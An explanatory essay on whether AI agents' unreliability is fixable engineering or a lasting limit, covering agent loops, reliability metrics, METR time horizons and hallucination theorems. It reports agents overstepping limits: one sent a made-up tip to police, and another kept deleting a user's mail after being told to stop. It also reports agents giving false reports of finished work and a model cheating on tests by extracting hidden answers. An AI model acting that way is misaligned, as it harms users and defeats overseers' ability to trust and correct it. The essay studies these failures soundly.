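# Is the unreliability of AI agents an engineering problem or a lasting limit?

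## What it means for an AI agent to be unreliable

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps. It uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database, and gets the result of each use before taking the next step. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and fill in forms. The best agents complete tasks that would take a skilled person hours, but they sometimes fail at small tasks they usually manage, with no pattern that users can see. Some researchers consider this unreliability an engineering problem that will shrink as models learn to handle longer tasks, longer texts and more complicated instructions. Others think ambiguity, randomness and accumulating error leave some unreliability in any system of this kind. Both "unreliable" and "lasting" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement depends on which meaning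 a writer intends.

### How an agent works

An agent consists of a model and a harness. The model is a neural network that takes in and produces text. The harness is ordinary software that passes text to the model, carries out the tool calls the model requests, and returns the results. The AI company Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that testing an agent means testing both together, so a failure may come from either.

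The model and the harness work in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The harness puts together a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the computer it runs on and the user's request. The model then generates its answer in tokens, which are small pieces of text. It draws each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The answer is either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness carries out any tool call, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. A single user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which stop when the model produces a message instead of a tool call, whether or not the work is finished.

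A model's context is the text available to it at any step. Codex sends the full history with every call, and the model has no other record of what it has done. Every model has a context window, an upper limit on the number of tokens in one call. To stay under that limit, Codex "compacts" a long conversation by replacing the list of past messages and tool results with a shorter one.

### One task and four ways to fail it

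In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test built by researchers at the company Sierra, an agent serves simulated customers under a shop's written rules. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or exchange per delivered order, so if she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent has to find her order, look up the cheapest versions, calculate that the return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, get her consent and file the return with the refund going to the right credit card. A program then checks that the shop's database matches the one correct end state and that both amounts appear in the agent's messages.

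The agent may misread an instruction, for example by taking the shop's rule to permit one return and one exchange. PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* describes a misreading with odder consequences in one of Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model made up an eyewitness account and sent it to the police, whose system flagged it as spam. The list of prohibitions did not mention forms, and such a list leaves open whether a false tip counts as "destructive".

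An agent may also lose a fact. Mei Davis's wish to save as much as possible is a passing remark, and if it drops out of the context, the agent can carry out every later step competently and still produce the wrong result. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, lost an instruction this way. She asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was large enough to trigger compaction. In a post reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, she wrote that during compaction the agent "lost my original instruction". It then started clearing out her old mail, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records as an attempted deletion. Compaction explains the lost instruction, but it doesn't obviously explain why the agent carried on through three further messages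 telling it to stop.

A wrong step is a bad choice by an agent that has all the information it needs. If the agent files Mei Davis's exchange before comparing the two amounts, it makes an irreversible error, because it has used up the one change the shop allows and can't repair that later in the task. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) describe a case from a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent changed the name on the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Wang and colleagues also traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 42% it was a wrong decision despite adequate information, in 26% a fabricated fact or result, and in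 11% a result that the agent had misread or dropped. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents seldom acted on it. These shares are rough because a language model classified the errors and nobody checked how closely people would agree with it.

The last of the four is a false report of success. To use Anthropic's example, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Tosato (2026) measured similar misreporting by asking agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, then comparing their final messages with logs of the files they had opened. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, the final message misled the user, either by claiming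 a full review or by not mentioning the unread files. The agents that falsely claimed a full review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. False reports do more damage than their frequency suggests because they hide the other three kinds of failure from the person who could have corrected them.

### Accuracy and reliability

The usual score for an agent is its accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed, averaged over tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that fails on particular tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails at random. Reliability is how dependable an agent is beyond its accuracy: whether it repeats its successes, withstands small changes, fails predictably and limits the harm of its failures. The first of these properties, consistency,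 means getting the same outcome when the agent repeats the same task.

Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks five times, and both succeed in 80% of their attempts. The steady agent solves the same 80 tasks and fails the same 20 every time, while the erratic agent has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. After a few weeks with the steady agent, an employer knows which tasks to give to a person instead. The erratic agent could fail at any task, so somebody has to check all of its work.

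Two measures bring the difference out. The first, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k tries. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all k tries succeed, and Yao and colleagues introduced it for jobs such as customer service, where one success in several attempts is of little use to the customer. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

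pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

If an agent succeeds at a task 80% of the time and gets five tries, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2⁵, or 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The two agents' averages over the 100 tasks are as follows.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs | 80 | about 33 |
| Tasks solved in some runs only | 0 | about 67 |
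| Tasks solved in no run | 20 | almost none |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |

The erratic agent is worse than the steady one for unattended work, but it may well be better where a quick and trustworthy check exists. A programmer who can run automatic tests on each attempt and keep the first that passes will get an answer from the erratic agent almost every time, while more attempts by the steady agent add nothing. Retrying doesn't help Mei Davis, though, because her first completed return or exchange is final.

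In practice, testers have to estimate p from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. Eight successes in ten runs give 56/252, or 22%, for pass^5. The simpler method of raising the observed 80% to the fifth power gives 33%, and on average it overestimates agents' consistency.

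Real agents fall between the steady and the erratic one. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. The gap between pass^k, the chance of success in all k runs, and the average success rate raised to the power k shows how far failures cluster on particular tasks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when the chance of success in a single run, p, differs between tasks, or depends on something else that several runs share, such as a common prompt template, pass^k is the average of p^k. This is never smaller than the average of p, itself raised to the power k. In 2024, Yao and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model now long out of date, solved about 61% of the shop tasks at the first attempt and about 25% in all eight of eight attempts. The second figure would have been only 2% if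 every task had had the same chance of success, and 61% if the same tasks had failed every time. Much of the model's unreliability therefore came from particular tasks, though a good deal of it was still chance.

### Three meanings of a lasting limit

Calling unreliability a lasting limit can mean three things. It can mean that the limit is permanent in principle, because no design can bring the error rate to zero. It can mean that the limit is permanent in practice, because builders could lower the rate further but never far enough at a bearable cost. Or it can mean that the limit belongs to an architecture and will last only as long as people build systems in the present way. People arguing about agents easily switch between these claims, but evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

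A system that sometimes fails can still be reliable enough to use. In civil aviation, the American regulator's target, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and a passenger can reasonably ignore a risk that small. A proof that AI agents will always make some mistakes would therefore leave open how often they make them, which could be once in ten tasks or once in a billion.

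Reliability could also be limited in practice without being limited in principle. Engineers count reliability in nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. In *New Paper*, a plain-language companion to their study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on for each further nine. If they are right, a company that needs many nines may run out of money or patience before it reaches them. It may also need more nines than it thinks. PhillyVoice calculates that at a million tasks a day, a mistake that happens once in 10,000 tasks happens about 100 times a day. But if each further nine takes about the same effort, another is always achievable with more work, so their expectation is a reason to fear a limit in practice but doesn't support one in principle.

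Yue's inbox is evidence of the third kind. Her agent lost its instruction because of how its harness compacted, or shortened, the context. A different harness could exempt such instructions from compaction, or refuse to delete anything without a click from the owner. In an early version of Codex, the user had to start compaction by hand, and a written summary replaced the conversation. Bolin reports that compaction now runs automatically and carries over an encoded item meant to preserve more of what the model had understood. One lost instruction under one compaction scheme does not show that agents must lose instructions, or that preventing the loss would cost too much. Even with a better scheme, though, the agent might still misread the instructions it kept.

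### Friction

In *On War*, Book One, chapter 7, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz uses the word "friction" for whatever separates real war from war on paper, including the small failures that spoil a simple plan. "Everything is very simple in War," he writes, "but the simplest thing is difficult." He compares this to the last stages of a day's journey, which seem easy until the traveller finds no fresh horses, bad roads and a dark night. An army also seems easy to manage, but it consists of individuals, and the least important man in a battalion can cause a delay. Danger and physical exhaustion add to the friction, and so does chance, as when fog keeps a report from reaching the general. Clausewitz wants a commander to know friction so that he can overcome it "where that is possible" and doesn't expect a precision that friction rules out. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century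 War*, an article in *Naval War College Review*, argues that new sensors, networks and autonomous systems reduce some friction, amplify other friction and may add new kinds.

Many copies of a superintelligent AI, all with identical weights, would still face some friction in acting together if each could misread an order, lose a fact, take a wrong step or report a success that never happened. Some people expect such copies to avoid the friction that hampers human armies and organizations. Whether the copies' errors would be enough to hamper them depends on how low their error rate can go and on whether they fail at the same time.

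## The case that unreliability is an engineering problem

The view that unreliability is an engineering problem is based on past progress in reducing failures. A few years ago, language models lost facts in long texts, gave up partway through long tasks and broke simple instructions. These failures have become much rarer without a change in the models' basic design, even though they had looked like consequences of how the models work. If more training, larger models and better harnesses keep reducing failures, people should expect them to reduce the remaining ones too, unless someone can show how those differ from the earlier ones. For the view to be right, error rates have to fall low enough for the work, but not to zero.

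Upgrading to a newer model can remove many failures. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. METR (2026) listed six public test tasks that the older model could not complete every time. The success rate rose from 0% to 100% on a machine-learning task, from 0% to 83% on a task about finding a formula that fits some data, and from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100% on three others. It stayed at 0% on the sixth. The newer model therefore reduced both consistent and intermittent failures. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is very good at this type of problem, where the aim is to make a program or model score as well as possible.

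### Longer tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the most widely used measure of this progress, the 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR's current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, ranging from about a second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these times probably overstate what an expert would need at work, because the contractors lack the background that someone in the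 job would have. Where METR has no usable human time, it estimates one. When it released the collection in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026).

An agent attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the agent's 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has a horizon of 12 hours and β is 1. Its chance of success is then 92% on a one-hour task, 67% on a six-hour task and 33% on a 24-hour task. METR picks the h and β that make the agent's observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar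 ones. To see how much the result depends on the choice of tasks, it repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of families, tasks and attempts.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, so an agent's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest only in some runs.

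| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | 5 to 66 hours |

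The first four rows show METR's values from January 2026. In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives Mythos Preview's horizon as "at least 16 hours". From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years.

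METR has published several doubling times for this growth, which differ mainly because they start at different dates. Measured from 2019, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. Measured from 2023 it doubled every 131 days, and from 2024 every 89 days. At the slowest of these rates the horizon grows less than fourfold in a year, and at the fastest about 17-fold. The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older collection of 170 tasks, it was 165 days from 2023 on, compared with 131 on the new one. The new collection lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so measured growth was faster even though the models were the same.

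The growth rate nevertheless seems more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individuals would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that the reanalysis could not address.

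Time horizons have also grown exponentially outside software. In METR's July 2025 study *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming problems doubled every two to six months. On tests where an agent operates a website or a desktop, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but rose at similar rates, about two years behind. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though it cautioned that people may choose to build benchmarks in fields where progress is about to come.

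### Longer texts

A model that overlooks part of a long text will eventually miss an important fact. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and up to 30 documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when the document was near the beginning or the end. When it was in the middle, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo could do worse than it did with no documents.

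Later models learned to find a single planted sentence almost anywhere in a long text, so researchers made harder tests. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi and colleagues asked questions that shared hardly any words with the sentence that answered them, so matching words did not help. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Another test, MRCR, places several nearly identical requests in one long conversation and asks for the reply to a particular one, such as the third poem on the same subject, so the model has to find all the requests and track their order. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a version with eight such requests and about a million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the previous September, had scored 18.5%. These are a company's figures for its own models, but such a large gain in five months is hard to reconcile with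 the idea that this kind of network is inherently unable to handle long texts.

Length alone may not be the main difficulty. In video-understanding tests that METR examined, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and still got 67.4% right on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR also ran a small OpenAI model on 3,000 questions and found little or no relation between its accuracy and the length of the relevant footage. METR suspects that questions about long videos take about as many reasoning steps as questions about short ones. Long jobs are harder for an agent because the number of facts it must combine tends to grow with the length of the text.

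### More instructions

Early tests of instruction following used instructions that a program could check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. Zhou, Lu and colleagues built the best-known one, IFEval (2023), from 25 types of instruction and about 500 prompts. GPT-4 followed every instruction in about 77% of the prompts. By February 2025 Anthropic was reporting 93% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which left little room for better models to score higher.

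In practice, agents often have to follow many instructions at once. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (2025), Jaroslawicz and colleagues asked models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. When given all 500, the best model included 68% of them. Real instructions also conflict, as when a user asks for something that the company running the agent has ruled out. In *IHEval* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested whether models gave priority to the instruction with the higher authority, and the best open model they tried resolved only 48% of the conflicts correctly. Both results come from models that are now more than a year old, so they are better evidence of where the difficulty lies than of how large it is today.

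The trend in instruction following supports the engineering view less than the other two trends do. Part of the reason is that an instruction to include 500 listed words is clear, and a program can check whether the model included each one. No such check exists for the ban on "destructive" submissions in the case of the false police tip. Progress on checkable instructions may carry over to instructions like that ban, but IFEval's scores don't show how much.

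### What drives the gains

Kwa, West and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better logical reasoning and tool use. This is a strong point in favour of the engineering view because, if they are right, models reached longer tasks partly by failing less often and recovering from mistakes more often, not just by learning more facts about programming.

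Much of this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the trainer strengthens whatever led to success. It works best where a program can check the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics. Training on long tasks can also reward a model for noticing a dead end and turning back, which it could hardly learn from questions with one-line answers.

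Developers have also taught models to write out their reasoning before they act, so a model can catch a bad plan before it leads to a bad tool call. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, as the company's first "reasoning model" and puts its horizon at 40 minutes, ten times GPT-4's.

Automatic tests help during the work as well as in training. An agent that writes a function, runs the tests and reads the error message has a chance to fix its mistake before anyone else sees it. Small gains at each step can add up, so a modest improvement in checking may let agents complete much longer tasks.

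Other gains come from the harness, the software around the model. Newer harnesses manage the context better. OpenAI's Codex, for example, preserves more of the model's understanding when it compacts the context. Better tools can also fix failures that look like poor judgement. METR cites a finding by the OSWorld researchers, who built a test of desktop work, that inaccurate mouse clicks accounted for 75% of the failures they examined. A developer can fix inaccurate clicking without improving the model's judgement. The effect of the harness varies, though. When METR moved its tests from one harness to another, most scores hardly changed, and only two of the five models it compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better on the old one.

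Agents may now be speeding up this work. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. If that is right, more engineering effort goes into fixing agents' remaining failures every year. But benchmark scores mostly measure what models can do, and they can rise twice as fast without the company getting any better at preventing rare failures.

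### Can the trends be extended?

METR's measurements have become least certain for the most capable models. METR says that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and The Decoder counts only five of the 228 tasks that take people 16 hours or more. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* found similar fragility earlier, when only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours. In a post that METR (2026) published in January, one of the main researchers behind the measure wrote that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions the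 evidence doesn't fully support.

The 50% horizon, the headline number, can also fall when a company makes its agent more reliable on short tasks. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. This hypothetical model is strictly better than the real one, but its 50% horizon was nine hours instead of 12. Without occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve can stay high for longer and then drop more steeply, so it crosses the 50% line sooner. The 80% horizon, which nearly doubled in the same exercise, is a better guide to reliability.

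METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested on the same harness. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts with cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not regard any of these as a robust measurement, and it judged from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

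The lowest figure is the relevant one for anyone relying on the agent, because an employer who forbids a shortcut doesn't want the agent to take it, however good the result looks. Sol was one of the most capable models of its time and still cheated against instructions, so greater capability doesn't automatically make a model more obedient. But METR notes that the wording of the task and the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats, so part of the problem may be fixable with ordinary engineering.

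METR's test tasks also differ from real jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin uses METR's own published list of these differences to argue that the tasks are too artificial to show much about the replacement of human workers. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. No task involves other agents, and few require the agent to use a limited resource sparingly. Very few carry a heavy penalty for a single mistake, so the horizon contains little information about irreversible errors, such as deleting the wrong emails. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

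METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), partly addresses this criticism. Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did less well on work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

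Companies have also begun to publish results from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates varied widely by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct.

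Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes from such data that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do at work and that the gap is growing. He seems right that benchmarks overstate it. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four percentages, using the midpoint of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, far below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6 in its tests. But the fit also implies a doubling about every five months, which is not much slower than on the benchmarks. Naam instead compares growth in the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time, and finds that OpenAI's agents improved far more slowly than forecast. Four percentages are too few to settle the matter, especially as OpenAI's researchers may have given agents different tasks in October than in March. They do suggest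 that agents can improve quickly at hard work while still being well short of dependable.

Even a long and well-measured decline in errors would not show where the decline ends. Suppose one agent fails at 16% of its tasks and its failure rate halves every year, to 8%, 4% and then 2%. A second agent also starts at 16%, but one percentage point of its failures can never be removed and only the other 15 points halve, so its rate falls to 8.5%, 4.75% and then about 2.9%. With measurements as noisy as METR's, nobody could confidently tell the two apart in those years. After ten years, the first agent fails about once in 6,400 tasks and the second about once in 99.

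METR acknowledges the same difficulty in its own series. It has seen no sign that the growth in horizons is slowing, but it notes that the early part of a curve that later levels off looks just like an exponential, and that small differences in the data can then lead to very different estimates of the final level. Language models also occasionally fail at tasks that should be trivial for them, so METR tried a version of its curve in which the chance of success never rises above 99.5%. It took the idea from research on people, who by some estimates fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. The curve with this ceiling predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the curve without one. METR's data are therefore compatible both with an error rate that keeps falling toward zero and with one that stops at half a percent, and any reason to prefer one over the other has to come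 from how agents work and what people ask of them.

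## The case that some unreliability is permanent

Several groups of writers expect agents' error rate to stop falling before it reaches zero. They give different reasons, and they don't all mean the same thing by "permanent".

Some theorists argue that some unreliability is unavoidable in principle. They write mostly about hallucination, which is output that is plausible but false, such as a made-up title for someone's dissertation. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, conclude that nobody can eliminate it from language models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the claim to "any learning system operating over open-ended domains".

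Yann LeCun blames unreliability on the autoregressive design, in which a model produces its output one token at a time. PPC Land reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such models "doomed" in his slides for a September 2025 seminar at New York University, because every token brings a risk of leaving the set of correct answers. He wrote that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)", which limits his claim to this architecture. The redesign he proposes would learn how the world works from video and other sensory data and use that knowledge to plan.

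Others expect unreliability to last in practice. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* argues that AI "will (probably) remain unreliable", but admits that nobody can show this with real confidence. In *AI agents hype versus reality redux*, Marcus's forecast for reliable agents was "probably not this decade, except in narrow use cases". Narayanan and Kapoor, who think each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes about as much work as the last, also expect the problem to last. None of these writers offers a proof that better agents are impossible, and their arguments don't depend on one.

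### The diagonal argument

Xu and colleagues start from a simplified world in which every input (any finite string of text) has exactly one correct output. A model may train on any finite number of correct examples. It counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it gets at least one input wrong.

The proof puts all the models in a numbered list, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and does the same with the inputs. It then constructs an answer key that contradicts model 0 on input 0, model 1 on input 1, and so on down the diagonal of the table. Georg Cantor used the same device in the nineteenth century to show that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. With yes-or-no answers, the start of the table could look like this:

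| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 1 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | **no** |
| Answer key | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. If more than two answers are possible, the answer key can be built so that every model makes infinitely many errors. On each input, the key's answer can differ from the answers of all the models up to that number, so model 2 is wrong on input 2 and on every input after it.

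The argument assumes nothing about how a model works, so it is very general but also rather weak. It proves that every model errs in some possible world. But the proof defines the truth in that world to contradict the models' answers, and a shop does not write its returns policy to contradict what its agent is about to do. Xu and colleagues reason that the result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it. However, the result shows only that no single model would be right in every possible world, whereas an agent has to work only in the real one.

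*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes a stronger claim, that there is one computable answer key that no computable model fully matches. The proof needs a program that can list all computable models, and the paper argues that such a program exists because the models are countable. That doesn't follow if "all computable models" means every program that always gives an answer. The answer key would itself be such a program, so it would be on the list and would have to differ from itself. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only sets of models that a program can list, or by choosing a separate key for each model.

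*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) illustrates the diagonal argument with the request "Generate a grammatically correct sentence that you are incapable of generating." No model can comply, but the request is also impossible for a person and rarely comes up in practice.

The main reply is *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025). Suzuki and colleagues accept that every model errs on infinitely many inputs, but point out that those inputs may almost never come up. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, infinitely many outcomes involve more than 20 tosses, but their combined probability is less than one in a million. They prove that for any answer key and any distribution of inputs, some training method can push the chance of error below any chosen level, given enough correct examples.

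Suzuki and colleagues' method is to memorize the examples. It works only if nearly every input up to a certain length appeared in training, and 26 letters and a space can form about 10^143 strings of 100 characters. They don't recommend the method and say that real language should need less data. Their theorem shows that infinitely many errors don't necessarily create a practical problem, but it is no more useful than the diagonal argument for predicting how often a real agent will fail.

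The reply also depends on future inputs resembling the training examples. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) calls this a closed environment and argues that the real difficulty lies in an open one, where a model meets situations its training did not cover. This seems a better argument for permanence than the diagonal one, because no collection of past examples can include next year's tax rules or a product not yet invented. However, it doesn't estimate how much unreliability is permanent, and an agent can sometimes read the new tax rules before acting on them.

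### Facts that appear only once

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) regard it as obvious that hallucinations occur, because a model that gives every string some positive probability, as language models commonly do, will occasionally produce a false one. They set out to calculate how often they occur. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

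The theorem concerns base models, which have only been pretrained. In pretraining, a developer adjusts a model until the probabilities it gives to texts match those in a large body of text as closely as possible. Kalai and colleagues generously assume that all this text is true. They divide plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the number in each.

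They then use the model as a classifier, a program that sorts statements into valid and invalid. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Half of its test items come from the true training distribution and half are errors picked at random. If err_iiv is the share of test items that it misclassifies (the letters stand for "is it valid"), and err is the share of the model's own output that is false, then

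err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the share of the model's output that clears the threshold and the share of true training text that does.

The proof shows that a model will generate false statements if it can't distinguish them from true ones. The classifier can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model must be giving that error a probability above 1/|E|, and so must produce it at least that often. If it rejects a lot of true text, a well-calibrated model must also put a lot of probability on statements below that threshold. Valid statements can take up only a little of that probability, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest falls on errors.

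Kalai's own birthday is an example. The researchers asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for it three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different dates, all wrong. Suppose a model knows nothing about the date and gives each of the 365 possibilities the same probability. There are 364 possible errors, so the threshold is 1/364. Since 1/365 is just below that, the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and gets half of its test items wrong. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess would be wrong.

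Most facts are mentioned more often than a stranger's birthday but less often than Einstein's. For arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that a base model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the exact bound is about 18%.

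The bound proved by Kalai and colleagues applies to any system trained to match a distribution of text. Unlike LeCun's argument, the proof does not depend on the system producing one token at a time, and Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time. Generating whole sentences at once would therefore not be enough to exempt a new architecture from the bound.

Better models do remove other kinds of error. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A model can learn the rule for counting letters, but there is no rule for working out a person's birthday from their name.

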